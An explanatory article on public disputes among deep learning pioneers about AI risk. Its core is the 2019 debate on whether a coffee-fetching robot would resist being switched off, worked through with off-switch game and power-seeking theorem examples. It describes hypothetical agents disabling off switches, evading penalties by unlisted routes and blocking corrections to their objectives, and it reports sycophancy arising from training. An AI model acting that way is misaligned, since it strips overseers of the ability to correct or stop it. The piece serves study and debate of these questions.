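# Public disputes among deep learning pioneers over whether AI safety can wait for future designs

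## Who disagreed with whom, and about what?

Since 2019, several of the best-known researchers in artificial intelligence have argued in public about whether advanced AI would endanger people, and whether work on making it safe can wait until somebody knows how to build it. They have argued in Facebook comments, at a debate in Toronto, on X and LinkedIn, and in many press interviews. The central figures are Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on deep learning. Deep learning means training large networks of simple artificial neurons on data, and nearly all of today's AI depends on it.

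ThePrint, an Indian news site, describes Hinton and Bengio as close friends of LeCun. According to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), by October 2026 LeCun was the only one of the three who was not deeply concerned about the risks. The three were not always divided this way. In the 2019 exchange, Bengio moderated more than he argued, summarising each side and looking for common ground, and he has since said that he played down the danger for a long time.

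### The people and their interests

LeCun worked at Meta (formerly Facebook) for most of the dispute, much of that time as chief AI scientist. Asked about his employer in *Yann LeCun*, a 2023 TIME interview, he conceded that working at Meta "colors my opinion, to some extent", but added that it also let him see people's motives from the inside. He left in November 2025. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that he left partly because Meta decided to commit entirely to systems like ChatGPT, which he thinks will never reach human-level intelligence.

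LeCun's new company is Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, or AMI Labs. Fortune (2025) named him as its executive chairman and reported that, before launching, it was in talks to raise money at a valuation of roughly $3.5 billion. It went on to raise S$1.3 billion (about US$1 billion), according to Singapore EDB, the city-state's investment agency. The company builds "world models", the parts of a system that predict what will follow from an action. A driver who brakes when a ball rolls into the road is using a world model in her head, because she expects a child to follow. According to *Real World. Real Intelligence*, the company's own description, such a model lets a machine work out the consequences of its actions and plan a series of them to accomplish a task, subject to safety guardrails. A guardrail here is a limit that should rule out harmful actions whatever the task. LeCun calls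 the general scheme objective-driven AI.

Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and the founder and scientific advisor of Mila, Quebec's AI institute. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, according to Daou's *Safety vs Innovation?* (2026). In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports a further CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany in September 2026. LawZero's design, which Bengio calls Scientist AI, would estimate what is true or likely without pursuing goals in the world. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes one use for it, a system that would observe and judge other companies' models and block them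 where necessary.

LeCun and Bengio each now run or advise an organisation whose case for funding rests on his side of the argument. Their interests also overlap, because both gain if people conclude that the leading companies are building AI the wrong way. Bengio has been at least as frank as LeCun about how interests bend judgment. In an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) wrote that he had fallen into motivated reasoning so that he could go on with work he loved, telling himself that any catastrophic risks were remote and that others would fix them in time. He says the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made that position too hard to hold. Neither man's confidence should therefore count for much on its own, though these interests don't show whose arguments are right.

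Hinton is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. TechSpot's *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun calls AI apocalypse fears "complete B.S."* recounts that he left Google in 2023 and began to warn about the technology. He has no laboratory of his own to promote. His recent efforts have been political. In October 2026 he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, according to Constantin's *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026).

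Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard AI textbook and founded a research centre at Berkeley on keeping AI under human control. His book *Human Compatible*, which argues that researchers should change how they specify what machines are for, came out in autumn 2019, the same season he argued with LeCun on Facebook. He therefore had both a research programme to defend and a new book to sell. Tony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State, took LeCun's side. He and LeCun had just written the magazine article that started the argument.

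The remaining three joined the disputes from 2023 onward. Andrew Ng founded DeepLearning.AI, which teaches people to build AI systems, and still signs the opening letter of its newsletter, including the November 2026 issue, *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic’s IPO*. He also runs a fund that starts AI companies, so heavy regulation would hurt his business interests. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, studies how much, if anything, AI systems understand, and is known for doubting inflated claims about them. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In March 2023 the institute organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

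### Five terms

An **objective function**, or "objective" for short, is the quantity that a system's makers build or train it to maximize or minimize. A satnav's objective might be to minimize minutes of driving. It may then send a driver down a farm track to save ninety seconds, because the objective leaves out other considerations, such as the condition of the road.

An **agent** is a system that chooses and takes actions in pursuit of a goal. A program that picks a restaurant, books the table and pays the deposit from your card is an agent, while one that only lists restaurants near the theatre hardly counts.

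**Architecture** means the basic design of an AI system, meaning its parts and how they learn and act together. Petrol and electric cars, for example, have different architectures. A seat belt works in both, but a procedure for battery fires is useful only for electric cars, and nobody could have written it in detail before knowing there would be a battery. Much of the dispute over timing is about whether AI safety work is more like the seat belt or the fire procedure.

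A **large language model**, or LLM, is a system that learns to predict text and then usually gets further training to follow instructions and carry out tasks. People use one when they ask ChatGPT to draft a cover letter. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a post of September 2026, describes two stages of training. The model first learns to imitate an enormous amount of human writing. Developers then adjust the network step by step, through trial and error, to make behaviour they judge good more likely and behaviour they judge bad less likely. In this second stage, they reward the model for right answers to problems that a computer can check, for completing tasks with software tools, and for whatever human raters approve of.

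The last of these is an everyday example of **misalignment**, a gap between what a system pursues and what its makers or the public want. People tend to rate text higher when it tells them what they want to hear. Bengio points out that a model trained on those ratings will therefore flatter users, even though nobody at the company asked for this. The harm is usually slight, but it can be serious when the user is confused or in distress and the model agrees with everything.

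### Three questions that the quarrels mix

Deep learning pioneers disagree about whether capable machines would seek power. Those who think they would rely mostly on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals give a capable agent the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. On this view, a machine could become dangerous just by pursuing the task it was given, without ambition or malice. LeCun disagrees, and told TIME that there is no correlation between being intelligent and wanting to take over.

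LeCun and Russell disagree about whether engineers can build safety into AI. LeCun says they can, and in the same interview he proposed hard-wiring a machine's objectives so that it could not produce anything that broke its guardrails. Russell thinks the usual approach cannot deliver this. In the 2019 thread, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he saw no hope of working out the right values in advance and installing them in the machine, and he concluded that researchers had to change the way they do AI.

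The general case for waiting is that safety work on superhuman AI should wait until someone has a credible design for such a system. LeCun said in 2019 that until somebody had "a hint of a beginning of a design" for an autonomous machine of real intelligence, people in the debate were arguing about the sex of angels.

These three questions are easy to confuse, partly because LeCun gives the reassuring answer to all of them and partly because some common replies sound as if they answer a different question. For example, someone who says "we would notice the danger and stop" is making a claim about timing and institutions, namely that there will be enough warning and that the people in charge will act on it. The reply sounds like a denial that machines would be dangerous, but the speaker is accepting that they might be.

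In the 2019 thread, people answered the questions separately. Bengio did not expect such machines soon and thought it reasonable to believe that researchers would one day be able to handle misalignment, but he still held that it was not too early to start thinking about the problem. Zador agreed that aligning machines with human values was important and unsolved, yet he regarded talk of killer robots as a distraction from more serious effects of AI on society.

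Other combinations are just as coherent. Someone could accept that powerful machines would resist control and still want to wait, because a remedy for a machine nobody can describe will probably be wrong. Someone could also think that machines have no tendency to seek power but refuse to wait, because people who seek power could misuse them. Bengio raises a version of this worry in the thread when he says that a single person, stupid or greedy for power, might unleash a dangerous system, which would be alarming even if the system were not superintelligent.

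The answers to these questions are partly related. Waiting does little harm if safety is cheap and easy to add, but it could be ruinous if safety takes decades of research. Still, answering one question does not settle the others. Even a mathematical proof that a certain kind of machine would resist being switched off would not establish whether engineers could build another kind, or when they should start.

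### The main exchanges, and what survives of them

| Date | Exchange | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2019 | LeCun and Zador against Russell on Facebook, with Bengio mediating, on whether a machine would resist being switched off | Lightly edited copy of the thread |
| June 2023 | Munk Debate, Toronto: Bengio and Tegmark against LeCun and Mitchell, on whether AI poses an existential threat | Full recording |
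| October 2023 | LeCun and Bengio on Facebook, on whether AI could cause human extinction | Press summary |
| October 2023 | Hinton against Ng and LeCun on X, on whether talk of extinction serves large companies | Posts, and quotations in the press |
| August 2025 | Hinton's proposal to give AI "maternal instincts", and LeCun's reply | Press reports of a talk; a LinkedIn post |
| February 2026 | Bengio and LeCun, on whether AI systems should have goals | Copy of LeCun's post |
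| September to November 2026 | Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, on recent incidents and how much time is left | Signed articles, interviews, reports of lectures |

The Munk Debate is the best documented of these, since anyone can watch it and hear what each speaker was answering. The 2019 thread is the second best documented. A member of an online forum copied it, including long comments from both sides. The copyist tidied the formatting, fixed some typing errors and offered to make changes at the request of anyone quoted. The comments carry no times, so where several people were writing at once, a reader sometimes has to judge from the wording which remark a reply was meant for.

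The later social media quarrels are less well documented. According to The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can’t agree on how dangerous it is*, a short Canadian newsletter item, the Facebook argument of October 2023 began when LeCun urged experts who did not believe in extinction threats to speak up. Such a summary is good evidence that the argument took place and roughly what it was about, but poor evidence of anyone's exact reasoning.

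A blogger pasted LeCun's post of February 2026 into a conversation with a chatbot and published the whole conversation as *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026). The chatbot at first mistook the blogger for the post's author. The conversation quotes LeCun's text continuously, but Bengio's side, from a summit in Delhi, appears only in LeCun's paraphrase. An opponent's paraphrase is weak evidence of what Bengio meant, so his own writings are the better guide.

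By the autumn of 2026 the researchers were mostly addressing the public. Bengio set out his view in signed pieces, while LeCun gave his in an interview with Forlini. Hinton was answering Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and in November he used a lecture series in Toronto to warn that time for safety work was running short, as Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*. These statements are recent and easy to date, but they are less useful than the Facebook thread in one respect, because nobody in an interview has to reply to the other side's best point.

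## Would a robot told to fetch coffee resist being switched off?

*Don't Fear the Terminator*, a short opinion piece that Zador and LeCun published on Scientific American's website in September 2019, began that year's thread. They argue that people expect clever machines to want control because they tend to treat intelligence and the urge to dominate as one thing. They trace this tendency to human descent from often violent primates, among whom intelligence helped individuals to dominate others and leave more offspring. Zador and LeCun define intelligence as the ability to gain knowledge and skills and use them to pursue a goal, which leaves open what the goal is. Animals get their basic goals, including survival, from natural selection. AI systems never went through that process, so Zador and LeCun think they can serve whatever goals people set.

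Zador and LeCun support this with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Males of both species fight over mates, which suggests to Zador and LeCun that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

The animal comparison is a good argument against the idea that intelligence by itself leads to a wish to rule. But it is weak evidence about machines, because every animal in it evolved. Evolution may well produce survival instincts, but that doesn't show that only evolution can produce something that works like one.

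Besides, the people most worried about power-seeking AI mostly accept the premise. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow explains in *Instrumental Divergence* that Nick Bostrom, whose writings did much to spread the worry, thinks any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. Bostrom worries about instrumental convergence, which concerns means rather than final goals.

Elliot Olds, a commenter under LeCun's post, raised this question almost at once. In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he gave the example of an AI whose goal is to make as much money as possible on the stock market. He argued that it would resist shutdown, because it couldn't earn money once it was off, and would try to become more powerful, because power would help it earn. Olds added that he had never seen LeCun address the point directly.

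### Russell's example, with numbers

Russell answered Olds's comment with a toy Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of an agent that chooses actions, moves between states with given probabilities and collects rewards. In Russell's MDP, the robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The optimal policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state that collects the most reward on average. Russell said this policy includes pressing the button, although the model contains no hatred, ambition or survival instinct.

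Russell and LeCun had disagreed about this before. LeCun had told the BBC that robots would have no drive for self-preservation because nobody would build one in, and Russell had told Vanity Fair that this was mathematically false.

Nobody in the thread gave numbers, but a simple example makes the dispute easier to follow. Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 0.01 chance that the human will switch the robot off before it gets back. If the robot doesn't interfere, its expected value is 0.99. If it first disables its off switch, a milder step than the one Russell described, its expected value is 1. Because the robot is designed only to maximize expected coffee, that difference of 0.01 is enough to make it disable the switch.

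The replies to Russell all amount to changing this example in some way.

| Change to the example | Leave the switch alone | Get round the switch | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.99 | 1 | Russell |
| The objective includes a penalty of 0.05 for disabling the switch | 0.99 | 0.95 | LeCun |
| The penalty stays, but the robot finds a way round the switch that the penalty doesn't cover | 0.99 | 1 | Russell |
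| No penalty, but disabling the switch carries a 0.2 chance that somebody retaliates and stops the robot | 0.99 | 0.8 | Zador |

### LeCun's safeguards

Bengio asked LeCun about Russell's point, and LeCun replied with a numbered list. His first point was that once the robot has brought the coffee, its instinct for self-preservation disappears and you can turn it off. That is true in this example, because after delivery the robot has no more reward to gain by disabling the switch. But it doesn't help anybody who wants to stop the robot on its way to the kitchen, and it depends on the task having an end. Suppose the robot has to bring coffee on each of 100 mornings, with a 0.01 chance each morning that somebody switches it off for good before it delivers. It can expect to deliver about 63 coffees if it leaves the switch alone, and 100 if it disables the switch. Olds's trading system is closer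 to this case, since there is always another trade to make.

LeCun's main reply was that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms, which are parts of the objective that penalise harmful behaviour. He later compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true, but he saw no reason why anyone would leave out the brakes.

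The 0.05 penalty in the table is a brake of this kind. It works because it is larger than what the robot stands to gain by disabling the switch, which is the chance of shutdown multiplied by the value of the coffee. But the chance of shutdown can change. If the robot does something alarming and the human becomes 10% likely to reach for the switch, leaving the switch alone yields only 0.9, while disabling it and incurring the penalty yields 0.95. The penalty therefore becomes too small just when somebody needs the switch. The designer could solve this particular problem by making the penalty enormous.

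A bigger penalty doesn't deter an action that nobody thought to penalize. The robot might lock the kitchen door behind it, or start its trip only when the human has gone out. The switch still works in both cases, so the penalty doesn't apply and the robot can expect 1 again. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher, had wondered, like LeCun, why anyone would build such a machine. Richard Mallah, another commenter, told her that there are too many caveats to write each of them into an objective, and that people have strong incentives to make money from AI before it is safe enough. Russell told her that researchers build misaligned machines "all the time", because the standard method is to fix an objective in advance and have the machine optimize it.

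LeCun did not claim that designers would foresee everything. He proposed correcting gaps in the objective as they came to light, which raises the question of whether designers would have enough warning and time. The example supports Russell on the narrower question of whether safeguard terms are enough when the robot starts work, unless somebody can show that the list of forbidden actions is complete, which LeCun did not try to do.

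He also argued that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than hardwired objectives, since otherwise it would be hard to explain why orangutans don't try to dominate. This got no direct reply. The one-trip example partly supports him, because the robot's reason to stay on is worth 0.01 there and a modest penalty outweighs it. But the strength of the reason depends on the stakes, and over 100 mornings it is worth 37 coffees. An optimal policy also, by definition, takes even a small advantage that an animal may well ignore. The thread left open whether advanced AI will be more like the animal or the policy.

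### Zador's retaliation, and the "set of measure 0"

Zador questioned whether switching off the human is the optimal solution. If the robot isn't omnipotent, he argued, killing people is risky, because humans will retaliate or build "protector robots" whose only purpose is to stop other robots from killing them. If it is omnipotent, it has endless gentler ways to keep itself running, such as putting an impenetrable force field around the switch. He concluded that killing all humans would be optimal only in something close to "a set of measure 0", a mathematical term for a set that a random choice has zero probability of landing in, such as a single point on a dartboard.

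Russell sarcastically asked whether 2+2 is not 4 because the answer would change if one of the 2s were a 3. He had defined a particular MDP, and the result holds in that MDP. Zador replied that 642 and −638 are a correct answer when someone asks for two numbers that add up to 4, but hardly anyone would call them a natural one.

Russell and Zador were defending different claims. Russell gave a counterexample to the view that a machine without a survival instinct has no reason to protect itself. One case is enough to refute that view, but it doesn't show how common such cases are, which is what Zador wanted to know. Zador also changed the act under discussion, from a robot resisting one human to the destruction of humanity. Even if extermination is almost never optimal, resistance may still be common. The force field, which Zador offered as a harmless alternative, is itself a way of resisting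 shutdown, as Russell pointed out.

Zador's point about retaliation is stronger. If there is a 0.2 chance that somebody stops the robot for tampering with the switch, tampering yields 0.8 and the robot does better to leave the switch alone. Whether resisting is riskier than complying depends on the robot's abilities. If it can tamper discreetly enough to cut the risk of retaliation to 0.005, tampering yields 0.995 and is again the better choice. Retaliation is therefore a good defence only against clumsy machines, and Russell was worried about skilful ones.

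LeCun's last two points also describe things that would make resistance riskier for a machine. He noted that every machine is open to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent creature. He also said that, given similar computing resources, a specialized machine designed to neutralize a rogue one would win, because specialized machines always beat general ones. He gave no evidence for this strong claim in the thread. Bengio read Russell's reply to mean that the specialized machines could be misaligned too, and would be armed. LeCun answered that they would be more like police than an army, with authority over AI systems only.

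Bengio suspected that part of the disagreement was about how much risk to accept. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing misalignment, while Russell would not be when the remaining risk was existential.

### Would a robot in doubt keep its switch?

Russell wanted machines that are unsure what their objective is, rather than a longer list of penalties. He had worked out the idea three years earlier with colleagues at Berkeley. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) contrasts it with the view that an AI has no reason to resist shutdown unless somebody programs one in. For that view, the paper cites a 2015 news story about what "Facebook's artificial intelligence expert", presumably LeCun, thinks of the future.

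The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot's purpose is to do what is good for the human, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. It is considering an action, and it can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the action is clearing a desk. This is worth +2 to the human if the papers on it are rubbish, and −1 if they include the only copy of a draft. The robot assigns these two cases probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

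- Acting at once yields 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8.
- Switching itself off yields 0.
- Waiting for a human who knows what is on the desk yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2, because she allows the good clearance and stops the bad one.

Waiting is better by 0.4, the expected harm that the human prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting beats both acting and switching off whenever the robot thinks the action might be good or bad and the human always chooses what is better for her. The result doesn't depend on a penalty for tampering. That matters for the dispute with LeCun, because a robot that finds a way around the human that its designers didn't list gains nothing and loses the benefit of what she knows.

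The game also helps to explain the coffee robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a robot that treats the human's use of the switch as a random event. For this robot, waiting is never better than the best of its other two options, acting and switching itself off. If the human allowed the desk-clearing half the time regardless of what was on the desk, waiting would yield 0.4 and the robot would do better to act. Russell's coffee MDP makes the same assumption. The robot's objective is certain, and the human switches it off with a probability that carries no information about whether fetching the coffee is a good idea.

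According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the advantage of waiting therefore disappears when the robot is certain of the action's value, because it has nothing to learn from the human. If the action is good, the robot is indifferent between acting now and first asking a human who never makes mistakes, but it prefers not to ask one who might.

An uncertain robot may also stop deferring if the human makes too many mistakes. In the desk example, if she makes the wrong choice with probability *e* in either direction, waiting yields 1.2 − 1.6*e*. Acting at once yields 0.8, so the robot should bypass her if she errs more than a quarter of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child a big red off switch.

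*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the analysis to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error. The robot should wait if the harm the human prevents is greater than the good she prevents by mistake. The kind of error can matter more than the number. A lax human who stops only half of the bad clearances, but never a good one, makes waiting worth 1.0. A nervous human who stops every bad clearance and also 40% of the good ones makes it worth 0.72, so the robot overrides her. Uncertainty may therefore not be enough to make a robot defer to a cautious person.

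For a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from waiting:

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here E[π′] measures how much more willing the human becomes to allow an action as its value to her rises, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty increases the gain if her choices follow her interests. A robot that expects the action to be very good or very bad for her (a large |μ|) stands to lose more each time she overrules it.

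The advantage can also disappear if the robot has another way to learn what it needs to know. It could disable the switch, read the papers and then decide. This yields 1.2 without the human's help, which is better than waiting if she ever makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation of their model, in which the human is the only source of information.

Designers also cannot simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a robot given more doubt than the evidence supports defers more and is less useful, and that its usefulness falls more steeply when it has more actions to choose from.

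Wängberg and colleagues list other ways to get a machine to accept shutdown: making it indifferent to shutdown, keeping it from learning that shutdown is possible, and making it prefer to be off. Bengio said in the thread that he liked Russell's approach, in which an AI holds back from actions that might hurt people. The off-switch game gives some support to LeCun's general optimism, since on paper engineers can design a machine that keeps its off switch for good reasons. But the game assumes that somebody has already built a robot whose purpose is the human's good, and much of the argument between Russell and LeCun is about whether anybody can.

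### How many objectives favour staying on?

Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, was trying to prove a version of instrumental convergence when the thread appeared. He later wrote that the participants had been debating the wrong question. He thought they should have specified an environment, said which objectives they thought an AI was likely to have, and asked how likely power-seeking was to be optimal, or to result from training. Russell's single example and Zador's "measure 0" could then have been compared as claims about probability.

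In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues cite Zador and LeCun's article for the suggestion that people fear power-seeking AI because they imagine machines as human. They reply with a mathematical argument that the tendency to seek power comes from the structure of the environment.

They count how often shutting down would be a robot's best option. For example, suppose a robot can either shut down for good or carry on and eventually settle in any one of nine other states, and each of the ten final states has a different reward. Across all the ways of shuffling those rewards among the states, the off state gets the highest reward in only a tenth. A robot that maximizes its average reward over the long run therefore avoids shutdown in the other nine tenths.

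Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average value an agent can obtain from it across many possible reward functions, excluding the reward for already being there. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in the off state can expect 1/2. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in can expect 2/3, the average of the larger of two random draws. Having a choice therefore raises the reward an agent can expect before its reward function is known.

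*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) proves that in environments with suitable symmetries, at least half of the shuffled versions of any reward function favour keeping options open. In Pac-Man, for example, if the rules stay the same but the usual score is replaced, most reward functions make it better to dodge the ghosts, because a dead player is stuck on one "game over" screen while a live one can still reach thousands of other outcomes. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raises the bound from a half to three quarters for the small environment in the original paper, and suggests that perhaps one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

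This appears to weaken Zador's case, at least if the question is whether a robot would resist shutdown rather than whether it would kill everyone. But the theorems cover only optimal policies in finite environments where the agent can observe everything, and Turner and colleagues say that even superhuman systems are rarely optimal in complicated settings. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies.

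A more serious gap is that counting shuffles treats each of them as equally likely, though engineers don't choose objectives by shuffling. Turner and colleagues accept this and reply only that it may be hard to specify an objective without bad incentives. That was Russell's position in the thread, and the theorems don't prove it. Turner granted Zador and LeCun's point that people choose the objective and need not choose one that rewards seeking power. He also now thinks it is a mistake to treat reward as a specification of a system's goals. Reward changes a network during training, but the network may end up pursuing something else.

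### The philosophers' objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that are often conflated. The first is that power would help an agent reach its goals, the second is that agents will pursue power, and the third is that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Each is harder to establish than the one before. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The coffee robot can't have such scruples because it has only one goal. A machine with several goals may not resist being switched off, even if resisting would help with one of them. This argument resembles LeCun's reply about safeguard terms, and it faces the same difficulty of giving the machine the right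 scruples.

One of Thorstad's three objections to the theorems is that Turner and colleagues prove a result about avoiding shutdown, while the wider argument needs a claim about disempowering people. Turner and colleagues say they can't yet formally explain when power-seeking harms other agents. This gap matters a great deal for predictions of catastrophe, but much less for whether a robot would resist being switched off.

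Another objection uses a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single off state with a huge network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Turner could accept this, but then giving every machine a Dreamland would easily remove the danger. Or he could say that an intelligent agent would see that all those states are much the same. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour, and the fact that shutdown is only one state no longer tells us much about whether an agent would resist it. This is a strong objection to arguments that count states, but it doesn't undermine the coffee argument, because a robot can't fetch coffee in Dreamland.

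Thorstad also doubts that shuffled objectives reveal anything about a real agent. In his example, a man can help an old lady across the street or rob, blackmail or murder her, and he values only helping her. If his values were shuffled among these options, he would commit a crime in three quarters of the shuffles. This doesn't show that he is probably a criminal, or even that he narrowly escaped becoming one, because his upbringing didn't give him values at random. Thorstad expects the same of a capable AI with reasonable, if imperfect, training. The dispute is then about how reliably training instils values, which a proof about all possible objectives does little to settle.

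Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's goals are random, and still finds less convergence than Bostrom expected. In a one-off choice between two options, an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either, even when one is its own destruction. But he also finds that such an agent leans towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its current desires and give it more choices later.

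Gallow shows that the tendency to keep choices open can lead an agent to risk its own survival. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death and the same choice again if it lives. Other things being equal, an agent with random desires will more often pull the trigger, because only that option can lead to further choices. Gallow also describes an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources would only delay the delivery. He concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains grains of truth but is "mostly false".

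Even the tendency to preserve goals is in dispute. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's case depends on an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and examines whether existing accounts can support that case.

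In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) offers a partial defence against Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. An agent can affect nothing once it is switched off. If it stays on, it can usually get the same result by doing nothing, and it has other options as well. Staying on is then at least as good as shutdown for any goal and better for many, so a rational agent may give something up or take some risk to stay on.

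Much of the apparent disagreement between Gallow and Tarsney about survival comes from how they describe outcomes. Gallow lets an agent care about which option it took, so being off and being on but idle count as different results, and random desires may favour either. Tarsney's agent cares only about outcomes, so these can count as the same result. The coffee robot is an agent of Tarsney's kind because it cares only about whether the coffee arrives, so Russell's conclusion that it would resist being switched off holds.

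Tarsney also proves that an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome should choose the first option, which makes success certain, whereas the second gives it a probability of 5/6. An agent that wants only one of the four outcomes should choose the second, which gives it a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Which option gives more power, in a sense that predicts behaviour, therefore depends on what the agent wants.

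Tarsney argues that the prediction is firmer for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. He thinks instrumental convergence may do little to help predict what an agent will do in a world of many competing powers, where grabbing for more power is dangerous and closes off other things the agent might want. Zador's retaliating humans and protector robots belong to that second kind of world, and his argument depends on their ability to keep up with the machine.

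## Can a bad objective be corrected once harm appears?

LeCun could always answer the coffee robot example by saying that nobody would build it. In the second half of the 2019 thread, preserved in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell turned to systems that people had already built. He named social media systems that maximize clicks, photo-labelling software that minimizes total error, and fossil-fuel companies that maximize profit. The photo example referred to Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer who found in 2015 that Google's software had labelled pictures of him and a friend as gorillas. Software that only minimizes total error counts this mistake as no worse than confusing two dog breeds.

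LeCun argued that when an objective goes wrong, people can correct it once the harm appears, as they have long done with each other and with institutions. The debate then turned to how quickly people can make such corrections and whether a powerful system could prevent them.

### LeCun's case for repair

LeCun wrote that humanity has been fixing misaligned values for millennia. Parents teach children how to behave. Laws punish theft, so people who would like to steal acquire the subgoal of not stealing, and the desire for social acceptance has a similar effect. Laws also shape the aims of corporations and governments, which he counts as superhuman entities. He therefore thought Russell's problems belonged to law, economics and ethics rather than to AI as such.

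LeCun expected machines to be much easier to correct than people. A law can only attach a penalty to what people already want to do. If a thief has a one-in-ten chance of paying a $500 fine, the fine costs him $50 on average, so stealing $100 is still profitable. Engineers can change a machine's objective directly. LeCun also said that autonomous systems would need a trainable part in their objective, so that their handlers could teach them to behave without rewriting code.

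Bengio agreed that people have more control over machines. He hoped that learned values would handle unforeseen cases better than hard rules. He suggested treating companies the same way, by fining them for harming the common good even when they break no law.

The comparison with law is less reassuring than LeCun made it sound. He conceded that the control of corporations and governments occasionally fails, and called this "a considerably more immediate existential threat than AI". If law sometimes fails that badly after millennia of practice, its long history is a poor reason to trust it with something new. Law also works on people who already mostly share some basic values. LeCun mentioned the terms evolution has hardwired into humans, but a machine would have these only if somebody managed to put them there.

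His point about changing the machine directly is better, but it assumes that the machine will allow the change. A robot whose only objective is to deliver coffee will deliver less of it if somebody replaces that objective, so it has the same reason to block an edit as to block its off switch. Engineers may be able to build a machine that accepts edits, but the ease of editing software doesn't show that they will.

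### What Facebook changed

LeCun's main example was his employer, Facebook. He wrote that it had stopped maximizing clicks on links several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. He said it had also limited the spread of clickbait and favoured content shared by friends over content directly from publishers. He saw this as an ordinary case of people noticing bad side effects and dealing with them.

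Russell replied that the example supported his point, because Facebook had changed the objective only after finding that it was wrong. The platform wasn't very intelligent, but its reach made it extremely powerful, and its makers had still given it a bad objective, which LeCun had said only very stupid people would do. Russell was glad that Facebook could reset the system, but he assumed it was still optimizing some fixed objective inside a profit-maximizing corporation that nobody can switch off.

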